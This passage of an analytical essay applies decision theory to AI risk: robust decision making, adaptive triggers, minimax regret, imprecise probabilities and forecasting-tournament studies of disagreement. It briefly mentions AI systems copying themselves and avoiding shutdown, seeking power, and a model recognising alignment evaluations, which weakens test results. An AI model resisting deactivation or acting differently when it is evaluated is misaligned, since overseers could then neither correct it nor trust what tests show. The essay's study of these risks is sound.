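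The benefit of knowing the children's ages depended on how fast the teams could vaccinate. At about 35,000 doses a day, knowing the ages in advance would have prevented around 10,000 of 84,000 expected cases. Slower teams could not have reached the older children in time even with that knowledge, and much faster teams could have vaccinated a wide range of ages without it. Tests of AI models have the same limit, since a warning is of little use to a regulator that needs a year to act on it.

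### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the danger

*Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it is necessary to wait for better forecasts when forecasters disagree about how bad an outbreak will be. Sixteen research groups used 17 models in 2020 to predict the course of COVID-19 in a typical American county of 100,000 people. The county could reopen its non-essential workplaces at once, two weeks after cases peaked, when cases fell to 5 per cent of the peak, or not for six months.

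The models predicted very different numbers of infections for immediate reopening, but every model predicted more infections under that option than under any other. In the combined forecast, the median was 48,100 infections if workplaces reopened at once and 8,527 if they stayed closed. The forecasts of deaths were reasonably accurate. The combined forecast had a median of 73 deaths for a county that stayed closed, and the median reported by 84 similar counties that stayed closed was 48.

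The models could produce the same ranking because a measure often removes the same share of the harm whatever the total. If *H* is the harm when nobody acts and *r* is the share that a measure removes, the remaining harm is *H*(1 − *r*), so the measure with the larger *r* leaves less harm for any value of *H*. One forecaster may expect 1,000 infections and another 50,000, but they will choose the same measure if they agree on the share each measure removes.

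That agreement can disappear once measures have different costs. If measure A costs *c*ᴬ and removes a share *r*ᴬ of the harm, and measure B is cheaper but removes less, then A is the better choice only if

*H* > (*c*ᴬ − *c*ᴮ) ÷ (*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ)

Of the four options in the combined forecast, those that prevented more infections also required more days of closure. Staying closed prevented 82 per cent of infections and reopening two weeks after the peak prevented 46 per cent, but staying closed meant 88 more days without work. If the county would otherwise have 48,100 infections, those extra days prevent about 17,300 of them, or nearly 200 a day. If it would have only 5,000, they prevent about 20 a day. A council might accept the closure in the first case and refuse it in the second, in which case it would need to know the size of the outbreak.

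Shou-Li Li and colleagues had found a similar pattern for Ebola in 2017. The models they compared gave widely different estimates of the number of cases but fairly consistent results about which measures worked best, so settling the number of cases, which most divided the forecasters, was not the most useful thing to do. In *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control* (2019), Li, Ferrari and colleagues considered uncertainty about carrying out a response alongside uncertainty about the disease.

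Some of the disagreement in the 2020 exercise arose only because the groups interpreted the questions differently. In the first round, they gave different answers even for how many days workplaces would be closed if they never reopened, because they had counted from different dates. A discussion between rounds cleared up the confusion.

Two people can likewise agree on which of two equally expensive safeguards to buy even if one puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and the other at 10 per cent, provided they agree on what share of the risk each safeguard would remove. They may still disagree about whether to buy either. Agreeing on those shares is harder than it was for COVID-19, because AI researchers also disagree about how well the safeguards would work.

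### Hindsight and false alarms

Knowing how these cases ended makes some decisions look wiser than they were and others more foolish. If the panel's estimate in 1976 was right, an official who prepared for ten such outbreaks would expect nine of them to come to nothing. Preparing could still be the right policy, even though critics would call it a waste nine times out of ten. The decision to build the COVID-19 factories looks wiser in hindsight because several of the vaccines worked. If most of them had failed, people might now cite the same contracts as a standard example of government waste.

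The four cases are also a biased sample, because historians write about pandemics that came and campaigns that went wrong, but seldom about outbreaks that officials watched for a month and then forgot. The cases therefore cannot show how often early action is worthwhile. They are better evidence about how to act early, because the criticism of the 1976 programme does not rely on hindsight. Neustadt and Fineberg fault officials for not asking, in March, what evidence would make them change course.

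False alarms can also damage public trust. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* reports that starting and then stopping the 1976 campaign had lasting effects on people's willingness to seek vaccines and their confidence in official decisions. A television reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists trusted, and that it had now "lost its innocence". People might not listen even if the agency correctly predicted the next disaster.

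Sencer and Millar maintain that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than underreact. They blame much of the damage on presentation, especially Ford's decision to announce the programme himself, which made it look political. Neustadt and Fineberg put more weight on what the officials claimed. Sencer and his superior had refused to give odds, so the president heard only that a pandemic was possible and had no grounds for changing his mind as the months passed without one. Neustadt and Fineberg's explanation is more convincing, because a better announcement would not have helped the president decide when to stop.

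The calculation can include the loss of trust. Suppose that in the two-state example the government loses 10 units of public trust if the mitigation proves unnecessary, on top of the 20 it spends. Acting at once then makes sense only if the probability of high risk is above 0.50, instead of 0.39. The government that builds the mitigation but holds it back loses this trust only if a mistaken study leads it to use the mitigation when risk is low.

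## What can be decided when nobody agrees on the probabilities?

Suppose two ministers face the choice in the two-state example and both do the arithmetic correctly, but one puts the probability of high AI risk at 0.1 and the other at 0.6. At 0.1, the expected loss is 25.5 units from acting at once and 10.9 from doing nothing, so the government should do nothing. At 0.6, the losses are 50.2 and 60.4, so it should act at once.

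The two ministers could average their probabilities and use 0.35. That is below the threshold of 0.39, so the government would do nothing. But if they were joined by a third minister who also put the probability at 0.6, the average would rise to 0.43 and the government would act, even though nobody had learned anything about AI.

An expected-value calculation cannot settle a decision under deep uncertainty because the parties do not agree on the probability it needs. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call the usual procedure "predict-then-act", in which experts settle on a forecast and then work out the best response to it. This works well when the forecast is accurate and nobody contests it. Otherwise, people may argue about the forecast instead of comparing solutions, or choose a plan that fails because the future turns out differently.

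### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust decision making starts from a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts test the plan in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures, find out where it fails, and look for a version that does acceptably in most of them, rather than one that would be best if a single forecast came true. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the method. One of them, Robert Lempert, had earlier helped compare moderate and aggressive starts to cutting emissions.

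Lempert and colleagues describe how it worked for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which sells water wholesale in a part of southern California where suburbs were replacing farms. In 2005 the agency planned to meet rising demand by using 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water. It had not considered climate change, so in 2007 RAND helped it review the plan.

The analysts and the agency's managers first listed the options, what they did not know and what would count as failure. The six uncertain quantities included the future climate, the price of imported water and the agency's ability to carry out its own plan. The plan would fail if its cost, including the cost of any water shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the agency's best estimate.

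Next, a computer model simulated the plan up to 2030 under 200 different combinations of assumptions. The plan failed under about 120 of them.

The analysts then looked for what the failures had in common. Three conditions together explained the high costs: rainfall fell by at least 10 per cent, the amount soaking into the region's aquifers fell by at least 3 per cent, and climate change affected imported water more severely than expected. If any of these was missing, the plan did reasonably well. The agency could now prepare for a specific danger without having to decide how likely it was.

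Finally, they revised the plan and compared the new versions. Some versions fixed every investment for 25 years. Others had the agency check the gap between supply and demand every five years and take corrective action if it exceeded a set limit.

| Plan | Futures, out of 200, in which it costs too much |
|---|---|
| 2005 plan, never revised | about 120 |
| 2005 plan with five-yearly checks | about 30 |
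| The same with checks, plus more recycling and more storage for dry years now | 25 |
| 2005 plan with every proposed improvement now, never revised | almost none |

The last plan was the safest but the hardest to carry out, and the agency chose the third. Most of the third plan's gain came from the checks, which removed about 90 of the 120 failures without changing the agency's first steps. Lempert and colleagues report that even local people who doubted climate change supported the result.

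These figures do not mean that the original plan had a 60 per cent chance of failing, because the analysts chose the range for each assumption and would have counted fewer failures if they had included more wet futures. They also assumed that the agency would notice a growing gap and act on it every time. The count comes from the people who developed the method, and *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) lists wider evaluation of the method's effectiveness as a remaining task.

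The method can also show which assumption a disagreement depends on. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to keep a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, which the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury expected to cost taxpayers money. RAND analysts varied 17 quantities and found that the two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and how much compensation a future Congress would give uninsured owners. Both agencies had assumed it would give none. At almost any other level of compensation, the guarantee saved taxpayers money. People could then argue about whether Congress would leave uninsured owners without help after a huge attack, which is easier to judge than the likelihood of the attack.

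### Pathways and triggers

The Californian agency planned to change course if the gap between supply and demand passed a set limit. Passing that limit is an example of a trigger, an observation that planners name in advance and that sets off a planned change of policy. An adaptive pathway is a sequence of measures, each used until a trigger shows that it is time for the next. London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, is a well-documented example.

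The Environment Agency's plan for managing flood risk on the Thames benefits 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion, according to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. Because nobody knows how fast the sea will rise over the century, the agency drew up several pathways rather than building at once for the worst forecast or a middle one. The London Climate Change Partnership (2021) describes these pathways as adaptable to more than four metres of sea-level rise. All of them eventually include an upgraded or new Thames Barrier, the row of steel gates that closes across the river against storm surges.

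*An adaptation pathway in action* (London Climate Change Partnership, 2021) describes one trigger, for raising the walls downstream of the barrier. Planners estimate the water level at Southend, near the river's mouth, that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year. When that estimate exceeds 5.24 metres above the national reference height, the first stage of work is due, which raises the walls by 0.3 or 0.6 metres depending on the place. If the sea rises slowly, the work can wait. The planners only have to agree on what to do when the estimate passes that threshold, even if they disagree about when that will happen.

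Every five years the agency checks indicators such as sea-level projections, the condition of the defences and the number of homes at risk, and every ten years it updates the plan. The first full review led to large changes, which the Environment Agency lists in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. It moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. Higher walls there let the barrier stay open for more tides, and the agency says that closing it too often leaves too little time for maintenance. The review also moved the deadline for choosing the barrier's successor from 2050 to 2040. The advantage of the two favoured options had shrunk, so the agency decided to keep all the options open until then.

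Even this may be too slow. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates were closing more often than expected. Greenwich Wire (2026) notes that the agency had expected it to last until 2070, and the IET, an engineers' institution, gives the reported cost as at least £20 billion. The current plan allows 30 years between choosing a successor and having it in operation. If it takes that long, a barrier for 2060 must be chosen by 2030, and one for 2050 should have been chosen by 2020. The 2012 plan allowed 20 years, which would move the deadline to between 2030 and 2040.

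A trigger therefore has to precede the danger by at least the time the response takes. For AI, this can mean setting the trigger surprisingly low. Suppose a system becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 100 hours, and the defence takes two years to build. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated, it will grow about 34-fold in those two years, so work on the defence would have to start when systems could complete tasks of about three hours. Many people would regard a trigger that low as a false alarm. A review every five years, as on the Thames, would be far too infrequent.

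### Choosing by regret

A government can compare options without probabilities by using regret, the gap between a choice's loss and the lowest possible loss in the same state of the world. In the two-state example, mitigating at once gives the lowest loss if risk is high (70 units), and doing nothing gives the lowest loss if risk is low (1 unit). A government that mitigates when risk is low loses 20.5 units, so its regret is 19.5.

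We can add a fourth option to the version in which late mitigation removes only a quarter of the risk. The government can prepare while the study runs, perhaps by drafting emergency rules and hiring people to enforce them. Preparing costs 3 units, on top of the 20 that mitigation costs. If the study then finds high risk, mitigation is as effective as if the government had started at once.

| Choice | Regret if risk is high | Regret if risk is low | Largest regret |
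|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Never act | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Wait for the study, unprepared | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Prepare, then follow the study | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A common rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much more the government loses than it would have lost with perfect foresight. If preparing is an option, the government should prepare under this rule, because its regret is then at most 3 units. Otherwise, it should act at once.

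Preparing also does well when the options are compared by expected loss. When the probability of high risk is 0.3, its expected loss is 24.7 units, compared with 29.2 for waiting unprepared, the best of the other three options. Preparing has the lowest expected loss at any probability between 0.12 and 0.85, so two ministers who put the probability at 0.2 and 0.8 could both vote to prepare.

This result depends on generous assumptions. The assumed cost of preparing matters least, since preparing would have the smallest maximum regret at any cost below 19.5 units, although by expected loss, at a probability of 0.3, it is worthwhile only below 7.5. The assumption that preparation keeps late mitigation effective matters more. If some of the harm arrives before the study ends, preparing still has the smallest maximum regret only if the prepared mitigation can remove more than about a third of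 the risk. The strongest assumption is that the study always gives the right answer.

### How the list of futures and options changes the answer

Suppose the study might produce no answer. A government that has prepared would then have to guess. If it mitigates and risk is low, it loses 23.5 units where it could have lost 1, a regret of 22.5. If it holds back and risk is high, its regret is 33. The largest regret from preparing is therefore at least 22.5. The largest regret from acting at once is 19.5, so the rule now favours acting at once.

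Because the rule ignores probabilities, a one-in-a-million chance that the study fails changes its answer just as an even chance would. Comparing expected losses is much more sensible because it takes the chance of failure into account. If the probability of high risk is 0.3, a 1 per cent chance of failure raises the expected loss from preparing only from 24.7 to 24.8. Preparing remains the best choice until the chance of failure reaches 60 per cent.

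A remote possibility can determine the result of any rule of this kind. If the government were nearly certain that risk was low, and had only the three original options, under the rule it would still have to spend 20 units on mitigation. Analysts have to decide which futures are too far-fetched to include, and that reintroduces an unstated judgement about probability.

The choice also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose preparation is again left out, and someone proposes subsidising the rapid spread of AI. The subsidy would turn the loss of 1 unit into a gain of 9 if risk is low, but would lead to a loss of 200 if risk is high. Under this rule the government would reject the subsidy, because its largest regret is 130. But the subsidy improves the best available outcome if risk is low, so acting at once now has a regret of 29.5 in that case. Waiting still has a largest regret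 of 25, so it becomes the recommended choice. The government has switched from acting to waiting because of a proposal it rejects, which gives lobbyists a reason to make proposals they don't expect anyone to adopt.

These problems affect robust decision making less when it does not rely on a single worst case. The Californian analysts described the conditions under which the plan failed and let the managers decide how seriously to take them. But the analysts still had to choose which futures and plans to test, and testing cannot show that a plan fails in a future nobody thought to include.

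### When free evidence looks harmful

An adviser may be unable to give a single probability of high AI risk and might say only that it lies between 0.1 and 0.6. Philosophers call such beliefs imprecise probabilities and represent them by a set of probabilities. Good's theorem, that free evidence can never be expected to make a decision worse, assumes that the decision maker has a single probability.

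Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give an example in which the theorem fails. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. Someone will flip a fair coin to choose an urn, then draw a marble from it. You can take a bet in which you win 3 if the marble is black and lose 1 if it is white.

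Before the coin lands, the chance of black is exactly one half, because any shortage of black marbles in one urn is matched by a surplus in the other. The bet is worth 1 on average, so you should take it. Now suppose you can find out, for free, which urn the coin toss selected. If it is urn X, you have no idea how many of its marbles are black, so the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. The same is true of urn Y. Philosophers call this widening of a precise probability into a range *dilation*.

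People who judge each option by its lowest expected value would take the bet before learning which urn it is, but refuse it afterwards, whichever urn it turned out to be. They can foresee that learning will leave them with 0, while staying ignorant is worth 1, so they would pay up to 1 to avoid being told.

A regulator could end up in the same position. Suppose it knows that exactly one of two AI designs is dangerous, but not which one. It also knows that a developer will choose between them at random, so the probability that the new system is dangerous is one half. Once the regulator learns which design the developer chose, it can no longer give a useful probability that the system is dangerous. If it plans for the worst, it will restrict the system whichever design was chosen, even if it would have allowed the system when the probability was one half.

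Bradley and Steele blame the worst-case rule, not the evidence or the range. They favour a more permissive rule, which rejects an option only if some other option is better according to every probability in the set. They compare the set to a committee in which each member holds one of the probabilities. By Good's theorem, each member expects to do at least as well by learning first and then making their own preferred choice. That choice will still be open after the evidence arrives, because the rule never rejects an option that some member considers best. So learning is not definitely worse for any member, and the rule always permits it.

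The permissive rule still allows paying to avoid the evidence, and they argue that every plausible rule for imprecise probabilities does too. They started from the principle that such a payment is irrational, but end with the weaker principle that avoiding free evidence should never be the only permitted choice. Someone who finds the payment absurd may take this as a reason to insist on a single probability.

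The permissive rule can narrow a choice without settling it. For a government whose probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.6, it rules out never acting, because waiting for the study is better throughout the range. It also rules out acting at once, because preparing is better throughout. It leaves both waiting and preparing open, since waiting is slightly better at 0.1 and preparing is much better at 0.6.

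### What people have done with these methods for AI

So far, writers on AI governance have mostly proposed these methods rather than used them. One proposal is to build a computer model in which governments, AI companies and the public each follow their own rules, then test a policy in thousands of simulated futures to find the conditions under which it fails. Another is to publish such a model so that think tanks can test their own plans and prepare for events that would disrupt those plans.

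Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, apply much of the same reasoning without a model. They consider AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Some leaders of AI companies expect it within four years, while the median estimate in a large survey of researchers was 2047 for a similar milestone. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often disagree widely about timing and risk. They therefore advise planners to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for a war without first agreeing on how likely it is.

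They recommend that governments first fund things that would help in every scenario: technical experts, the capacity to test AI systems, ways to track their abilities, and forums for international coordination. For AI companies, they suggest safety research and testing. The advice is sensible, but they reached it by argument and did not compare these options with alternatives. Most of the measures for governments are also ways of learning about AI, and learning is worth little if the response would come too late.

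Sarma and colleagues time other measures according to the kind of evidence relevant to each. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, even before companies sell those systems widely. Help for displaced workers can respond to actual job losses, but governments must set up the benefits and training programmes years earlier. This is the preparation option again, with the expensive part delayed until evidence shows it is needed.

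They want concrete triggers, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, because AI has already passed several milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and policy hardly changed. They add that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people dispute their meaning once AI has crossed them. Their triggers would therefore start a reassessment, whereas AI companies' safety frameworks tie particular safeguards to particular dangerous abilities.

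A reassessment can account for new circumstances, but it also gives everyone who dislikes the planned measure another chance to delay it. An automatic trigger seems better when the response is minor and easy to reverse, because a false alarm does little harm. When the response is burdensome or permanent, a review is worthwhile if the danger leaves enough time for one. The indicators can also quickly go out of date. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues described AI models as having limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in sensitive areas such as hacking. That description was soon out of date, as the AI Security Institute's work with Claude Mythos Preview showed. Sarma and colleagues rightly suggest that annual assessments may be too slow.

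They also set out the standard argument for preparing early, that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much, and then object to it. Taken to extremes, the argument can justify almost any spending, because someone can always point to a possible catastrophe. The harms of excessive caution are also easy to overlook. Rules may favour large companies over new ones or hold back defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. If the shortest forecasts are right, many of the recommended preparations would not be ready in time.

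Nobody appears to have done a full robust-decision analysis of whether to study AI risk or reduce it. Such an analysis would test research, preparation, immediate safeguards and combinations of these in thousands of possible futures. The futures would differ in how quickly AI improves, whether the research succeeds, how much delay weakens the safeguards and what rival developers do in the meantime. Analysts could then report which beliefs would justify each choice, as they did for terrorism insurance.

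The main obstacle is the lack of a good model. Hydrologists know roughly how rain becomes groundwater, so the Californian analysts could trace the effects of a drier climate. No one has a comparable account of how a year of safety research changes the chance of losing control of an AI system. Analysts might run a poor model thousands of times, varying its assumptions, and still miss the future that mattered. They could reduce this danger by using several rival models, as the COVID-19 forecasters did, and looking for measures that do well in all of them. If think tanks all built on one shared model, they would probably make the same mistakes at the same time.

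## How much can research on AI risk change what people decide?

Two ministers who disagree about the probability of high AI risk might agree to fund research, hoping it will narrow their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested how much people with opposing views on AI change their minds, and what evidence they think would persuade them.

In 2022 the institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were specialists in a threat such as AI or nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records of predicting events up to about two years ahead. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The two groups had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's views (Karger,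 Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

### Eight weeks of argument

Perhaps the two sides had not argued for long enough, or had not understood each other. To find out, the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025, Rosenberg and Karger's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The study brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and met in pairs by video, where each had to summarise the other's case.

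The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median concerned forecast fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the median sceptical forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Some of this small change had nothing to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

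Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong for AI to kill everyone, while the concerned group thought that many things would have to go right for people to survive. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments, and the concerned group doubted that past rates of change were much of a guide to something as new as advanced AI. These are disagreements about what counts as good evidence, which research on AI systems cannot easily settle.

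### Scoring a question by how far the answer would move people

The participants and researchers also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the larger risk. They came up with about 250 questions, most of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants took about ten minutes to forecast each of the best 33 and about an hour on each of four others.

Each forecaster gave the probability *p* of an existential catastrophe, the probability *q* that the crux event would happen, and the probability *p*₁ of a catastrophe if it did. The researchers then worked out *p*₀, the probability of a catastrophe if the event did not happen. The score for the question is

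*q* × D(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *q*) × D(*p*₀, *p*)

where D(*a*, *b*) = *a* log(*a* ÷ *b*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *b*))

D measures how far an answer would move the forecast from *b* to *a*. It uses logarithms because a change from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 per cent. An event that would greatly change the forecast but almost certainly won't happen gets a low score, as does a likely event that would change it little.

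The raw score is hard to interpret, so the researchers divided it by the highest score possible, that of an oracle who reveals for certain whether the catastrophe will happen:

−*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

The result is the "percentage of maximum value of information". In one of their examples, someone puts the risk at 20 per cent and thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. That person's estimate of the risk will rise to 28 per cent if this happens and fall to 15.7 per cent if it does not. With base-10 logarithms, the question scores 0.0045 and the oracle 0.217, so the question is worth about 2 per cent of the maximum.

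This measure counts changes in belief, whether or not they would lead anyone to act differently. Despite its name, it therefore differs from the value of information that economists calculate before a decision.

### What would change each side's mind

Among the questions with an answer by 2030, each side's highest-scoring one was whether people who already reason as that side does would change their minds. The concerned group's top question, at 2.43 per cent of the maximum, was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned forecast would fall to 6 per cent, but the median sceptic's would not change. The sceptics' top question, at 1.15 per cent, was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would come to put the risk at 5 per cent or more. One question with a later deadline scored higher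 for the concerned group, at 8.93 per cent. It was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year by 2070, but the group was almost evenly split over whether such growth would raise or lower the risk.

The concerned group would also learn a lot from a war between major powers or an agreed solution to the alignment problem. The sceptics cared more about progress in lethal technologies and about AI systems caught seeking power. Several much-discussed questions scored zero for the median person on both sides, including whether the US economy would grow by 4 per cent a year and whether the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release.

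These rankings are rough because, with so few participants, chance could explain the order of many of the questions. People within each group also often disagreed about which way an event should shift their views. When Rosenberg and colleagues used each person's highest-scoring question, the median score rose to 5.3 per cent for the concerned group and 9.5 per cent for the sceptics.

The question that would do most to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a laboratory. METR tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. The study illustrates the question's effect with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

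| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

Combining their two estimates of what METR will find gives a probability of about 22 per cent, and on that basis the researchers expect the answer to remove 5.35 per cent of the disagreement. (They measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale. A plain average of the two possible gaps is 21.7 points, about one point less than now.)

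Even this small gain depends on giving Blake's view some weight. By Yael's own estimates, the possible rise and fall balance out, so Yael should expect the gap to stay the same. Any consistent forecaster's possible changes balance out in this way, because someone who expected new evidence to lower their estimate should already have lowered it.

The gap narrows only if METR finds nothing and the concerned group becomes less worried. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A reassuring test result is therefore weaker evidence now, and could even mislead people, as the early ozone models did.

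### Looking for better questions

To find more informative questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, first interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee named plausible events that would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters said how the answer to each would affect their views.

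The researchers then compared 13 of these with the ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. The table gives the top five from each set, with each question's average percentage of the maximum score.

| From the interviews | Score | From forecasting websites | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Success at "superalignment" | 0.28% |
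| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting or free movement | 3.55% | A computer passes the Turing test, as in a well-known bet | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Emulation of a brain | 0.23% |
| Developers try to disable an AI system that has sought power | 1.59% | Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

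Among questions with an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. If there were no difference, a result this strong would occur by chance about one time in 40. Among later questions, those from the interviews were 11 times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the websites do not choose questions for what they reveal about extinction. It also depends on eight people's quick forecasts of very unlikely events decades away. McCaslin and colleagues add that the method takes a lot of work. Still, it makes sense that asking specialists what would change their minds works better than picking popular questions. But even the best question scored only about a sixteenth as high as the oracle.

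That question is also nearly useless for deciding whether to act early, because its answer comes after AI has killed large numbers of people. The superforecasters tended to value evidence of concrete harm, while the specialists put more weight on evidence about AI systems' capabilities and alignment, which can appear sooner. A government that waits for evidence that could persuade a sceptic may therefore have to wait until the harm it wanted to prevent has already happened.

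### When a changed belief changes a decision

In the two-state example, a catastrophe costs 1,000 units, and a mitigation that costs 20 units halves its chance. The mitigation is worth buying if the overall chance of a catastrophe is above 4 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues give two hypothetical forecasters whose questions are about as informative as the best question for the median participant on each side:

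| | Estimate now | If the crux event happens (20% chance) | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

The concerned forecaster should buy the mitigation and the sceptic should refuse it, whatever the answers to their questions. The answers would therefore be worth nothing to this decision, even though they would change beliefs a good deal. If the mitigation cost 10 units, the threshold would be 2 per cent. The sceptic's question would then be worth 1.4 units, and the concerned forecaster's would still be worth nothing.

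By the same arithmetic, the two groups, with final medians of 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent, would disagree about whether to adopt any measure that halves the risk and costs between 0.6 and 100 units. Both would adopt such a measure if it cost less and reject it if it cost more.

The range in which sceptics and concerned participants agree may be wider than it sounds. Suppose that a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people and that a government values each life at $1 million, a low figure for a rich country. Britain's recent $800 million package for AI security would then be worth the money to the median sceptic if it removed one part in 12,000 of the risk, and to the median concerned participant if it removed one part in 2 million. One sceptic thought that a 1 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity was "too damn high", as was a 25 per cent chance, and that both called for the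 same policy response.

That is plausible for cheap measures, but not for a long halt to AI development, which could cost trillions of dollars. The calculation also leaves out how far off the catastrophe might be, and it would justify much other spending on remote dangers. Still, it suggests that for a modest programme, the important question is whether the programme works. The two groups may or may not agree on that.

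Their forecasts give some indication. The table shows how much lower each group's median risk estimate would be if an event happened by 2030 than if it did not.

| Event | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| The US adopts at least 5 of 12 proposed AI policies | 35% lower | 29% lower |
| Business investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 61% lower | 55% lower |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI development of at least six months | 59% lower | 10% lower |
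| Careful thinkers mostly accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 92% lower | no change |

The two groups are surprisingly close on regulation in relative terms, even though their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than a hundred. They are far apart on alignment, so a concerned funder might pay for theoretical research that a sceptical one would consider worthless. These figures should be read with caution because the forecasts do not isolate the effect of a policy. A participant might take new regulation as a sign that AI had become alarming, which would hide some of the regulation's benefit. The sceptics may also have dismissed the alignment question because the concerned group would choose its judges.

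The two sides also differ about timing. When participants were asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being, the median concerned participant put the total risk at 40 per cent and the median sceptic at 30 per cent. The concerned group placed most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Someone who expects the danger in the 2040s has much less time to study it before acting than someone who expects it four centuries later, even if they roughly agree about how likely it is to happen eventually.

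### What the first results showed

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
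| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Sarma and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an experiment that ran from 2021 to 2023. By its second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

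Across all 38 questions, though, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the specialists. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended past trends, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

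Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk. This weakens a popular reading of the 2023 study. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary argued that the case for high risk was probably weak if it could not persuade people with good forecasting records. Those records are some evidence of good judgement, but we cannot yet use them to tell whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

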